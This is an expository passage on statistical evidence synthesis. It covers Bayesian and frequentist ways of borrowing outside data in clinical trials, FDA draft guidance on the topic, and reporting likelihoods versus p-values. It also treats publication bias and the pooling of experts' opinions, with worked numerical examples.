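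The meta-analysis therefore treats outside evidence as further data and starts from a flat prior. Readers with other priors can calculate their own posteriors from just the two published numbers. For example, a sceptic's prior might have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10, which gives it a weight of 100. The sceptic's posterior would then have mean (125 × 0.16 + 100 × 0) / 225, or 0.089, and standard deviation 1/√225, or 0.067.

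| Reader | Prior | Posterior | Probability that the drug helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the meta-analysis as it stands | Flat | 0.16 (0.089) | 96% |
| Sceptic | 0 (0.10) | 0.089 (0.067) | 91% |
| Enthusiast | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.222 (0.067) | Over 99.9% |

A frequentist would not accept the 96% in the top row as a probability, although the frequentist analysis uses the same numbers. Many readers treat a published interval as a posterior anyway, and so adopt the flat prior without choosing it. Under that prior, an effect of 50 is as plausible as an effect of 0.1. Harrell thinks flat priors are usually silly for this reason, since everyone knows that most treatments are not miracle cures. The flat prior does little harm when the data are precise, but here the sceptic's estimate is not much more than half the flat-prior estimate.

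### What random effects change

The calculation so far assumes that the two trials share one true effect. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for heterogeneity by adding its variance, τ², to each trial's own variance. A common formula estimates τ² from how much the results disagree, which gives 0.02 here. The weights become 1/(0.04 + 0.02) = 16.7 and 1/(0.01 + 0.02) = 33.3. The more precise trial's share of the weight falls from 80% to 67%, and the combined estimate becomes 0.20 with a standard error of 0.14.

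The new estimate of 0.20 also describes a different quantity, the average effect across settings like these two. The effect in the next hospital could be higher or lower, so a prediction for it has to include τ² again, which gives 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The sceptic has to decide which quantity the prior is about. If it is about the average, the posterior mean is 0.067 with a standard deviation of 0.082.

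A flat prior on the average reproduces these figures if the analyst treats τ as known, as the usual random-effects calculation does.

### Confidence distributions

Some frequentists want to report more than an interval without going as far as a posterior. A 95% confidence interval is one of many a study could report. Calculating the interval at every level from 0% to 100% and stacking them gives a confidence distribution, which is a curve over the possible values of the parameter. The middle 95% of the area under the curve spans the 95% confidence interval, the middle 50% spans the 50% interval, and so on. For a normally distributed estimate, the curve is centred on the estimate and its standard deviation is the standard error.

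Frequentists can combine confidence distributions from separate studies into one. For the two trials above, inverse-variance weighting gives a curve centred on 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.089, the same as the flat-prior posterior. A frequentist can then say that there is 96% *confidence* that the drug helps, meaning that the method would be right 96% of the time over many repetitions.

In *Incorporating external information in analyses of clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2013) used this approach to add outside information, including expert opinion, to trials where patients either respond or don't. They compared it with a full Bayesian analysis and found that, with skewed priors, the posterior estimate of the treatment effect sometimes fell outside the range between the prior's estimate and the trial's. They call this the "discrepant posterior phenomenon"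 and report that it does not occur with confidence distributions.

It sounds like a mistake in the arithmetic, but lopsided counts produce the same kind of surprise:

| Source | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | 60 of 100 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 points |
| New trial | 5 of 10 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 points |
| Both, added together | 65 of 110 (59%) | 45 of 110 (41%) | 18 points |

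Both sources show a difference of 10 points, but a Bayesian who starts from even priors and assumes each recovery rate is the same in both sources gets a difference of about 18. This happens because nearly all the data on treated patients come from the outside evidence, where patients did better whether or not they were treated, while nearly all the data on untreated patients come from the new trial. Combining only the two differences would give 10.

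The better answer depends on the patients. If each recovery rate is the same in both sources, 18 is the better estimate because it is based mainly on the two large groups. If the outside patients had a milder illness, an analyst who reports 18 mistakes a difference between populations for an effect of the treatment, as one who merged the RBX2660 trials would have done. Combining only the differences avoids the surprise, but it also discards what each source showed about the recovery rates themselves, which sometimes matters.

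The frequentist guarantee also weakens when an analysis includes expert opinion. Representing an opinion as a confidence distribution treats it as the result of an earlier study. The 95% intervals will contain the truth 95% of the time only if the expert is about as reliable as such a study would have been.

### One posterior, two error rates

The two routes give the same posterior, but a frequentist can assign them different error rates. Suppose a new trial will estimate a drug's effect with a standard error of 1. An outside study has already estimated the effect at 1, with the same standard error. The trial team starts from a flat prior and will declare success if the posterior probability of benefit exceeds 0.975.

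If the new estimate is x, the posterior has mean (x + 1)/2 and standard deviation 0.71. The trial succeeds when x is above 1.77, compared with 1.96 without the outside study.

When the outside result is built into the prior, it becomes part of the method, so a frequentist who imagines repeating the trial keeps the prior fixed and lets only x vary. If the drug does nothing, x exceeds 1.77 in 3.8% of repetitions. That is the type I error rate, which was intended to be 2.5%.

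If the outside result is treated as data, it varies from one repetition to the next. The trial succeeds when the two estimates add up to more than 2.77. If the drug does nothing, their sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so it exceeds 2.77 in 2.5% of repetitions.

If x is 1.9, the probability of benefit is 98.0% and the trial succeeds on either route. The error rates differ because they describe different sets of imaginary repetitions. The 2.5% is an average over all the outside results that a useless drug could have produced:

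| Outside estimate | Type I error rate of the new trial |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 59% |

That average is reassuring only if new trials follow bad outside results as often as good ones, but a company is much more likely to pay for another trial after an encouraging result. If it runs a trial only when the outside estimate is at least 1, the type I error rate among the trials it runs is about 13%. The company's decision doesn't affect the posterior, because the posterior already uses the outside result that prompted the decision.

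### Why strict error control leaves nothing to gain

A trial's power is its chance of declaring success when the drug works. Borrowing outside evidence is attractive as a way to gain power without enrolling more patients. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that, for many common designs, borrowing can't increase power without also raising the type I error rate.

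In the frequentist argument, the outside result is a fixed number once it is known, so any rule for declaring success, however elaborately it borrows from that result, amounts to a list of new results that count as success. For many designs there is a uniformly most powerful test, which has at least as much power as any other test with the same type I error limit, whatever the size of the real effect. That test uses only the new data, so a borrowing rule that respects the limit can at best match its power.

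They illustrate this with a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children. A response rate of 20% would be no improvement, and the type I error limit is 5%. Without borrowing, the trial needs at least 13 responses to succeed. The researchers then borrow from an adult trial in which 12 of 40 patients responded, and declare success when the posterior probability of improvement is above 95%. The chances of success in the last column come from a binomial calculation.

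| Method | Responses needed | Type I error rate | Chance of success if 40% of children respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 87% |
| Each adult counts as half, or a hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 93% |
| Power prior with the weight estimated from the data | 11 | 16% | 96% |

To bring the error rate back under 5%, the researchers have to raise the posterior threshold to 97% for the methods in the middle row and 99% for the one below. All of these methods then need 13 responses again, so the adult data make no difference. A deliberately silly method, which uses the adult data only if the children's response rate exactly matches the adults', does worse. Once the researchers control its error rate, the trial succeeds with 12 responses, fails with 13, 14 or 15, and succeeds again with 16 or more.

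The same thing happens in the example with standard errors of 1. Restoring the 2.5% error rate means raising the threshold from 97.5% to about 98.2%, and the trial then succeeds only when x is above 1.96. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) therefore recommends comparing a borrowing method with an ordinary test that has the same inflated error rate. Here an ordinary test with a 3.8% error rate succeeds when x is above 1.77, as the borrowing method does with the 97.5% threshold.

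The proof depends on treating the outside result as fixed. If that result is treated as random and comes from the same true effect, borrowing does help. With a true effect of 2, power rises from 52% for the new trial alone to 81% for the two studies together, while the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues accept this but say it amounts to analysing both studies as one trial, which is not the usual situation.

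The proof also assumes that a uniformly most powerful test exists. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) points out that no such test exists for basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once. Borrowing between the diseases can therefore raise power for the combinations of effects researchers care about most, although most borrowing methods don't control the error rate by themselves.

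### Replies to the proof

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would still let researchers borrow outside information, but they would give up strict control of the type I error rate and ask instead whether that information deserves trust. A drug has only one true effect. If the outside evidence describes that effect well, borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely, and it matters less how the method would have performed on a drug with a very different effect.

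TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, used a prior built from the investigators' previous trial. In *Bayesian methods*, the investigators acknowledge that this prior gives them more than a 5% chance of declaring a benefit if the treatment does nothing. They see no point in raising the threshold to compensate, because that would cancel the gain in power. They regard an objection to the error rate as an objection to using a favourable prior at all.

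Harrell goes further and advises Bayesians to decline politely when someone asks for the type I error rate. He says judging a Bayesian method by this rate is like judging a gambler by how many of the available losing bets he would take, instead of by how many of his bets he wins. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials and 10 of them work. If the trials pass 80% of the working drugs and 2.5% of the useless ones, then about 8 working drugs and 2 useless ones pass, and 22% of the drugs that pass are useless. If 50 of the drugs worked, only 3% of those that pass would be useless. The type I error rate is 2.5% in both cases. Harrell is right that patients should care more about how many of the drugs that pass are useless. But calculating that requires knowing how many of the drugs tested work, and the type I error rate became popular largely because it can be calculated without knowing this.

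Friede and Röver object that the calculation artificially fixes both the true effect and the outside result while the new data vary. In a long run of repetitions with one true effect, the outside study's result would vary too. They add that if the same reasoning were extended to fix the new data as well, the "error rate" of any test would be either 0 or 1.

This is a good argument against reading 3.8% as a long-run frequency. It works less well against a regulator who asks, "What if this drug is useless and the encouraging earlier study was a fluke?" That question deliberately fixes both the drug's effect and the earlier result, and 3.8% is the answer. The regulator should still consider how unlikely some flukes are. A useless drug would produce an outside estimate of 1 or more about 16% of the time, but an estimate of 3 or more only about 0.1% of the time, so the 59% in the table applies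 to a very unlikely situation.

If the worry is that the outside patients were different, Friede and Röver would put that possibility into the likelihood, for example with a separate parameter for the outside data, instead of adjusting the threshold for success. That seems the right place for it, but it doesn't guarantee a low error rate. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) tested a robust mixture prior in simulations where the outside response rate had drifted from the current one. Increasing the outside sample from 50 to 250 patients reduced the average weight on the outside evidence from 50% to 45%, but the type I error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.0% because the outside evidence had become much more precise. Full pooling gave an error rate of 62.7%.

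Others look for a compromise. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) set in advance how much extra type I error, or loss of power, a trial may accept, depending on how far the new data conflict with the outside evidence. In *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), researchers set a limit on how different the outside patients could be, and the method subtracts the worst bias that such a difference could cause. This controls the error rate in large samples, provided the limit is right. Without a limit, strict control means giving the outside evidence no weight. Researchers still have to use judgement, but a doctor can at least try to estimate how different the patients could be.

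### What the FDA asks for

A conventional trial normally has to keep its type I error rate at or below 2.5%. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability of a large enough benefit exceeds a threshold, and the FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 describes several ways for companies to set that threshold. They can choose the one that keeps the type I error rate at 2.5%, which the agency thinks may suit priors that contain no outside evidence and trials that change course as results come in. If the prior does contain outside evidence, they can interpret the posterior directly. A 98% probability of benefit, for example, leaves a 2% probability that the drug is ineffective, and whether that is low enough depends on the disease. The threshold can also reflect the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a good one.

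A company can drop the usual error rate only if the FDA agrees. It then reports other measures of performance, such as how often the drug really works among simulated trials that end in success. This is close to the figure Harrell wants. That proportion depends on which true effects the simulation includes, so the FDA asks companies to try several assumptions, including pessimistic ones.

Most of the guidance on borrowing aims to stop companies from picking favourable evidence. A company should search systematically, set its rules for including studies before it starts, explain each exclusion and include unfavourable evidence. The FDA prefers individual patient records to published summaries, and suggests that a company may benefit from choosing its borrowing method before seeing the results it will borrow. FDA statistician James Travis says in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that outside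 information used to support approval should ideally be about as good as data from a phase 3 trial.

The agency also expects companies to discount outside evidence where its relevance is uncertain. In a children's trial, adult results given full weight might meet the criterion for success before any child had enrolled, and could then outweigh the children's own results. The guidance recommends a prior centred on a similar benefit but with a wider spread.

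The FDA sides partly with the Bayesians on the type I error rate, advising against using the increase in this rate to measure how much a trial borrows. One of its reasons is that it makes little sense to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what happens when there is none. Another is that many methods borrow less when the new results are close to zero. The second reason holds for those methods, though the *Qualify-Then-Borrow* simulations show that borrowing less may not be enough. The first would also rule out checking what happens when the prior is wrong, which a regulator needs to know. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA asks for simulations in which the prior conflicts with the data, including the case of no effect. Companies will therefore still calculate something very like the type I error rate, but without a fixed limit on it.

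*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that two industry groups, PhRMA and BIO, supported the guidance in public comments but feared that its demands for justification and paperwork would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. Both wanted the FDA to make clear that the methods can be used beyond children's medicines and rare diseases. BIO also asked the FDA to state more clearly when a trial must meet the usual error rate. The American Academy of Pediatrics was concerned that companies might treat children as a single group, although adult data may be much more informative about teenagers than about small children.

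BIO's request seems the most important, since a company planning a trial now can't tell from the guidance alone which standard it will have to meet. Ji thinks the effects of tying Bayesian decisions to frequentist error rates need more research. The FDA published the guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", and Friede and Röver still called it a draft in October 2026.

Even when a company borrows from outside evidence with the agency's approval, its report should show how the posterior changes with different amounts of borrowing. Readers who trust the outside evidence less than the company did can then see roughly what they would have concluded.

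## What must a study report for readers to combine it correctly?

To update exactly on a study's data, readers have to multiply their own prior by the likelihood of those data. A report is therefore sufficient if readers can recover that likelihood from it, up to a constant factor.

The new recovery study needs to report only that 27 of its 40 patients recovered. If every patient has the same chance θ of recovering, the likelihood is proportional to θ^27 × (1−θ)^13, and knowing which patients recovered would not change it. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it keeps everything in the data that bears on the parameter. In *A Model of Scientific Communication*, Andrews and Shapiro (2021) show that when readers have different priors and face different decisions, a sufficient statistic serves each reader at least as well as any other report, provided readers make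 the best use of whatever report they receive.

Most studies don't reduce to two counts, so their authors have to choose among less perfect summaries:

| Report | What a reader can do with it | What a reader can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | Judge how surprising the data would be if there were no effect | The size of the effect and the precision of the study |
| Estimate with standard error | Update any prior, if the likelihood is close to a normal curve | The true shape of the likelihood |
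| Likelihood function | Update any prior over the hypotheses it covers | The support for other hypotheses |
| Posterior | Update any prior, after dividing out the study's own | The likelihood, if the study doesn't state its prior |
| Raw data | Fit a new model | Results that the researchers left out |

### P-values and standard errors

A p-value is the least useful of these on its own. An estimate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20 has a two-sided p-value of 0.046, and so does an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, but only the first result is compatible with a large effect. A reader can calculate the standard error from the estimate and the exact p-value, but not from the estimate and "p > 0.05".

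An estimate with its standard error is usually enough for the meta-analysis formula in the previous section, but not when the likelihood is far from normal. Suppose none of the 20 earlier patients had a side effect, while 3 of the 40 new patients did. The usual formula gives the earlier study an estimate of 0 and a standard error of 0. A meta-analysis would then give that study infinite weight and produce a combined estimate of 0, although three patients had the side effect. Multiplying the two studies' likelihoods avoids this problem. If the true rate were 5%, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no cases among 20 patients, and the combined likelihood peaks at 3 in 60, or 5%.

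Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, propose a check for economists. The researcher recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data (the bootstrap) and compares the spread of the results with the normal curve implied by the estimate and standard error. If the two are close, reporting the estimate and standard error is enough. If not, the researcher publishes the whole bootstrap distribution. They applied the check to the 2021 articles in the *American Economic Review* that had used a bootstrap, and found that the normal curve fit some quantities well and others poorly, sometimes within one article. The check takes little work and is worth doing, but it would not catch the problem in the side-effect example. Resampling 20 patients without side effects never produces a patient with one, so every resample would also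 give a rate of exactly 0.

### Why multiplying posteriors goes wrong

A single posterior can be as informative as a likelihood. If the study states its prior, readers can multiply the published posterior at each value of the parameter by the ratio of their own prior to the study's. Andrews and Shapiro use this reweighting to explain why one posterior can be enough for readers with different priors. The method requires the study's prior to be above zero wherever a reader's is. Readers also have to share the study's assumptions about everything except the parameter. In Andrews and Shapiro's example, an experiment tests whether phone calls persuade people to vote. Campaign managers can disagree about how much a call raises turnout, but for any given effect they have to agree on how likely people were to vote without a call.

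Combining several posteriors is where readers most easily go wrong. Suppose two studies each start from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observes 1.0 with variance 1. Each posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Multiplying the two posteriors gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, but this counts the prior twice. The correct formula divides out one copy:

$$p(\theta \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid x_1)\; p(\theta \mid x_2)}{p(\theta)}$$

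Each posterior has a precision (one over the variance) of 2, half from the prior and half from the data. Multiplying the posteriors gives a precision of 4, and removing one copy of the prior leaves 3. The correct combined posterior therefore has a variance of 0.33 and a mean of 0.67, the average of the prior mean of 0 and two observations of 1.

The error grows with the number of studies. With ten such studies, the right mean is 0.91, but multiplying the posteriors still gives 0.5, with a variance of only 0.05. Each further study that finds 1.0 makes the reader more certain of 0.5. An inverse-variance meta-analysis has the same error if someone enters posterior means and variances instead of each study's own estimates.

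Salamon and Rayhawk's *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* gives an example with a coin. Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance the coin is unfair, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each tosses it five times in private. Jane gets five heads and concludes there is a 65% probability that the coin is unfair. James gets four heads and a tail and concludes 39%. The average of their answers is 52%, but someone who had seen all ten tosses would conclude 83%.

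The average of Jane's and James's answers is too low because both answers include the same initial doubt that the coin is unfair. Jane's tosses are 7.6 times as probable with an unfair coin as with a fair one, and James's are 2.5 times as probable. Multiplying these likelihood ratios gives about 19, which raises the odds of an unfair coin from 1:4 to nearly 5:1. James's tosses are evidence for an unfair coin, even though his 39% sounds like disagreement with Jane.

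The same advice applies to ordinary conversation. Suppose you think Jack is brilliant and a friend thinks he is only fairly clever. If your friend knows Jack well, you should lower your opinion. But your friend may have met him once, been impressed, and then lowered their estimate because most people aren't brilliant. In that case you should raise your opinion, even though your friend said the same thing.

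Salamon and Rayhawk warn that the ratios must come from independent evidence. If a friend had watched Jane's five tosses and also reported a ratio of 7.6, multiplying the two ratios would raise the probability to 94%, although those tosses support only 65%.

### The case for publishing likelihoods

Journals could ask for likelihood functions instead of p-values. Each paper would then show how probable its data are at every plausible value of the parameter, and readers could multiply the functions from different papers and apply their own priors. For example, three small studies might favour a 60% recovery rate over a 50% one by ratios of 3, 4 and 5. A journal might dismiss each study as inconclusive, but together they would favour the higher rate by 60 to 1. Readers could also see conflicts more easily. Three trials can all report a significant benefit even though their likelihood functions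 peak so far apart that no single effect fits them all.

Likelihood ratios are also harder to manipulate by choosing when to stop. Researchers who test after every patient and continue for long enough are certain to get a p-value below 0.05 at some point, even if the treatment does nothing. But their chance of ever getting a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a particular false hypothesis over the true one is at most 1 in 20, however long they continue. This holds only if they named the rival hypothesis in advance. If they can pick whichever hypothesis fits best so far, they are again certain to reach 20 eventually.

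Reporting likelihoods moves some of the judgement from choosing a prior to choosing hypotheses. A likelihood curve for a single recovery rate is the same whether the 27 recoveries were spread evenly across ages or came from 18 of the 20 younger patients and 9 of the 20 older ones, so someone who later suspects that age matters needs the patient records. A likelihood ratio also doesn't show whether either hypothesis is good, since a poor explanation can easily have a higher likelihood than a worse one.

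### When the null hypothesis can't win

The choice of alternative hypothesis largely determined the main result of a 2026 study of medical evidence. *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios* (Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues, 2026) examined 936 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews published in 2025. All had p-values between 0.05 and 0.20, so none was statistically significant by the usual standard. For each one, the study compared the null hypothesis of no effect with the effect that the meta-analysis had observed. The likelihood ratio gave weak evidence for the observed effect in 74% of cases, was inconclusive in the other 26%, and never favoured the null.

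It couldn't have, because the observed effect is the value that fits the data best. For a normal estimate that lies z standard errors from zero, the likelihood ratio for the observed effect over the null is

$$e^{z^2/2}$$

which is never below 1. P-values between 0.05 and 0.20 correspond to ratios between 6.8 and 2.3. If every one of the 936 treatments had been useless, meta-analyses with p-values in that range would still have given ratios in that range.

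Their second analysis is more informative because it set the effects to be compared with the null beforehand. Among 732 meta-analyses, the share that favoured the null was 20% against a small effect, 55% against a medium one and 75% against a large one. For example, one of the trials from the previous section had an estimate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. Its data favour an effect of 0.10 over the null by a factor of 1.6, but they favour the null over an effect of 0.40, which is three standard errors from the estimate, by a factor of 55. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment is worth using needs the second kind of comparison, and can make it for any effect if given the whole likelihood curve.

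The companion study, *Area under the likelihood curve as a measure of evidential weight* (Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness. In 1,108 meta-analyses with p-values in the same range, an average of 94% of the area under the likelihood curve lay on one side of no effect. The p-values largely determine this result, since with a normal curve they require a share between 90% and 97.5%. That share is also the posterior probability under a flat prior, so a reader who takes 94% as the strength of the evidence has adopted that prior. The preset thresholds are again more useful. On average, 43.6% of the area indicated a benefit above the small threshold, but only 8.7% indicated a benefit above the large one.

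### Unknowns that studies share

Nuisance parameters make it harder to report a likelihood that readers can combine with others. Suppose two laboratories measure θ with the same model of instrument, every unit of which is off by the same unknown amount ν, and both use the same calibration run to correct for it. If each publishes a likelihood curve for θ alone, a reader who multiplies the curves counts the calibration run twice and overstates the precision, as happens whenever sources that share an error are treated as independent.

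Particle physicists often publish a profile likelihood, which uses the best-fitting value of the calibration parameter ν at each value of the quantity of interest θ. This makes it harder to see that a shared calibration has been counted twice, since two papers may have used different values of ν for the same instrument. Studies can avoid this by publishing the joint likelihood for θ and ν and listing the calibration as a separate factor, which readers can multiply in once.

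At a workshop at CERN in 2000, particle physicists agreed that they should publish likelihood functions. Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues (2021), in *Publishing statistical models*, go further and argue for publishing the full statistical model along with the observed data. The model is a formula for the probability of any data the experiment could have produced. Writing x for the main measurements and y for auxiliary data such as calibration runs, it has the form

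$$p(x, y \mid \theta, \nu) = p(x \mid \theta, \nu)\; p(y \mid \nu)$$

Inserting the observed x and y into the formula gives a likelihood. A reader can also use the formula to simulate results that didn't occur. Frequentists need such results to calculate error rates, and anyone can use them to check the method.

As Cranmer and colleagues note, a Bayesian usually absorbs y into the prior for the nuisance parameter ν and then treats only x as data. This gives the same posterior as keeping y among the data, but the choice affects what readers can do with the published study. If it reports y as data, they can make a prior from it using any starting prior they like. They may be unable to tell from the finished prior alone whether another study used the same calibration run.

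ATLAS, one of the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, released its first full models in 2019 and had published eight by mid-2021. *Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP* (2025) reports that theorists adopted them quickly, with all the major public tools for testing new theories against old results adding support. CMS, the other large experiment, has since published the model behind its 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson and plans to release models routinely.

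*IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (Feickert and Galli, 2026) reports that the Higgs discovery model has 672 parameters. A more recent CMS combination has over 10,000, and the full set of calculations took about two weeks on a computing cluster. Many models also open only in the software that created them. *HS3* (2026) introduces a common text format meant to solve this, but Feickert and Galli report that some exported files lacked information needed to rebuild the model. Experiments also haven't agreed on how to name their sources of error, so if two experiments give one shared error different names, a reader may treat it as two independent errors.

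A study of 27 recoveries in 40 patients doesn't need to report all this. The extra detail is worth reporting when studies share nuisance parameters or when readers will test theories that the original researchers never considered. Both were true of the supernova analyses, and a published likelihood for the distance ladder would have let readers identify the theories that fitted H₀ but not the supernovae.

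### Results that can't be true

Sometimes a study's estimate is impossible, such as a negative mass or a harmful effect from a treatment known to be harmless. Recording such a result as zero brings that estimate closer to the truth but biases the average across studies. Suppose the true value is 0 and many studies each estimate it with a standard error of 1. Half of the estimates will be negative. If the researchers record those as 0, nothing cancels the positive errors, and the average is about 0.4. A meta-analysis of 100 such studies would report 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, which looks like strong evidence for an effect that doesn't exist.

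Andrews and Shapiro distinguish a decision from a report to explain why researchers may be tempted to change an implausible estimate before publishing it. In their example, a trial tests whether deworming drugs help children gain weight, and everyone accepts that the drugs can't reduce weight. If a government had to set a subsidy equal to the published estimate, it would want negative estimates changed to zero, because a negative subsidy is a tax and taxing the drugs makes no sense. A government free to choose its own subsidy would want the original number, because a more negative estimate is weaker evidence for a large benefit, and changing it to zero removes that information.

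Scientists seem to report what their data show, even when they expected something else. In one trial, 15 children who took a deworming drug gained an average of 0.9 kg, while 14 who took a placebo gained 1.0 kg. The researchers had expected the drug to help, but they published the figures anyway. A later review of 22 estimates found four negative ones, none of which the researchers had changed to zero.

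The same reasoning applies to estimates that researchers have pulled towards an average. Pulling each hospital's result towards the overall mean, as in the empirical Bayes example, reduces the total error, which helps anyone who has to act directly on the published figures. But it can discard information that readers would have used, and a later analyst may pull the results towards the mean again. Andrews and Shapiro also consider a trial in which several treatments do equally well. A committee that has to pick one may as well choose at random, but a journal article that recommended one at random would hide the tie from doctors who had other reasons to prefer a particular treatment.

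Their argument assumes that readers know how to use an estimate that violates a known constraint. Someone who reads that a harmless drug reduced growth, and believes it, would be better off with an estimate of zero. A paper can help both kinds of reader by reporting the original estimate first and then one that takes the constraint into account.

Knowledge that a value can't be negative belongs in the prior, where the analyst applies it once to all the evidence. *Dangers of Unphysical Regions* recommends fitting all the runs of a repeated physics experiment together with one common parameter, so that runs with negative signals also contribute. Problems arise when a study reduces its posterior to a single non-negative number. Publishing the full posterior would do no harm, even if it excludes negative values, since ruling them out twice is the same as ruling them out once, and the shape of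 the remaining curve still shows where the estimate was.

### Studies that nobody sees

Readers who correctly combine every published result can still reach the wrong answer if unfavourable results were not published. Suppose a drug's true effect is 1, many teams estimate it with a standard error of 1, and journals accept only estimates above 1.96. About 17% of the studies are then published, and their estimates average 2.5.

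This bias affects both routes because they use the same inflated estimates. Better summaries don't help, because even the complete patient records of the published studies contain nothing about the missing studies.

The solution is to include the missing studies in the likelihood. If a reader knows that five similar studies ended without publication, each of them contributes the probability of an estimate below 1.96:

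$$p(\text{evidence} \mid \theta) \propto e^{-(2.5-\theta)^2/2} \times P(\text{estimate} < 1.96 \mid \theta)^5$$

This curve peaks at about 1 instead of 2.5. If the number of missing studies is unknown, analysts commonly divide the published study's likelihood by the probability of publication at each value of θ, which here also moves the peak to about 1. Once the likelihood is corrected, the analyst can use the study in the prior or as data and get the same, better posterior.

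Correcting for selective publication is difficult because journals don't announce a rule like "publish if the z-statistic is above 1.96". The analyst has to guess the rule or treat it as another unknown, and a few published studies provide little information about it. Registries that list trials before they start help by showing how many results are missing. Replacing p-values with likelihoods would remove one common threshold, but journals could just as easily come to prefer large likelihood ratios.

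### When readers have only opinions

Sometimes the evidence is unavailable, as when a doctor remembers that a drug seemed to work but not which trials showed it. Other people then have only the doctor's opinion to combine with their own. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a voter who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning and then reads a columnist who says 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%. The rule they favour, upco (from "updating on the credences of others"), multiplies the odds instead. Multiplying odds of 2 to 3 by odds of 4 to 1 gives 8 to 3, or 73%.

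*Pooling, Products, and Priors*, also by Pettigrew and Weisberg, explains when this matches what the voter would have concluded from seeing the columnist's evidence. The two bodies of evidence must be conditionally independent, the voter and the columnist must agree on the likelihoods, and the columnist must have started from an even prior. To see why the last condition matters, suppose one patient in five has an illness, and two doctors who haven't examined a patient each say 20%. Upco multiplies their odds, 1 to 4 each, and gets about 6%, although neither doctor has any evidence that the patient is healthier than average. Dividing out one copy of the shared prior brings the answer back to 20%. The same division turns Jane's 65% and James's 39% into 83%, where plain upco gives 55%.

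If nobody knows the other person's prior, upco has the same effect as multiplying the two priors and then conditioning on all the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be reasonable when the other person's prior reflects expertise. Someone who has handled many similar coins might start with a prior equivalent to ten imaginary tosses, half of them heads, and adopting those tosses lets others benefit from that experience. But if both people got their expectations from the same textbook, upco counts the textbook twice.

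Averaging also has a problem, although it looks safer. Suppose you would adopt either of two experts' opinions if you heard only that one, and would average them if they differed. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved in 1995 that you can follow this policy consistently only if you are certain that the experts will never differ. Upco doesn't have this restriction, because the combined probability can lie outside the range of the two opinions.

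Upco's result depends on which opinions people multiply. In an example from *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025), Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10, so both give the next toss a 30% chance of heads. Multiplying those odds gives 16%, which is far too low, since all the evidence points to about 30%. Upco works if they multiply their whole probability curves for the coin's long-run share of heads. If both started from flat priors, this gives the curve for 33 heads in 110 tosses.

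Babic and colleagues therefore recommend an evidence-first method, in which people combine their observations before calculating a probability. The 30% figure doesn't show how firmly each person holds it. If the next ten tosses all came up heads, Ahmed's estimate would rise to 36% and Beatrice's to 65%. The figure also doesn't show whether their observations overlap. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, the group has seen 100 tosses, not 110, and should count the shared ones only once.

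The method needs people who can list their evidence and identify what they share, which is hard for someone with only a hunch. When people can't do this, Babic and colleagues suggest using the method as a benchmark for judging a combined opinion. Suppose two analysts both start at a 50% chance that a company will make a profit, and each revises it to 30%. If they relied on the same report, the combined figure should stay at 30%. If each had separate evidence, it should fall to about 16%. Asking the analysts what they had read would therefore be more useful than asking them for more precise estimates.
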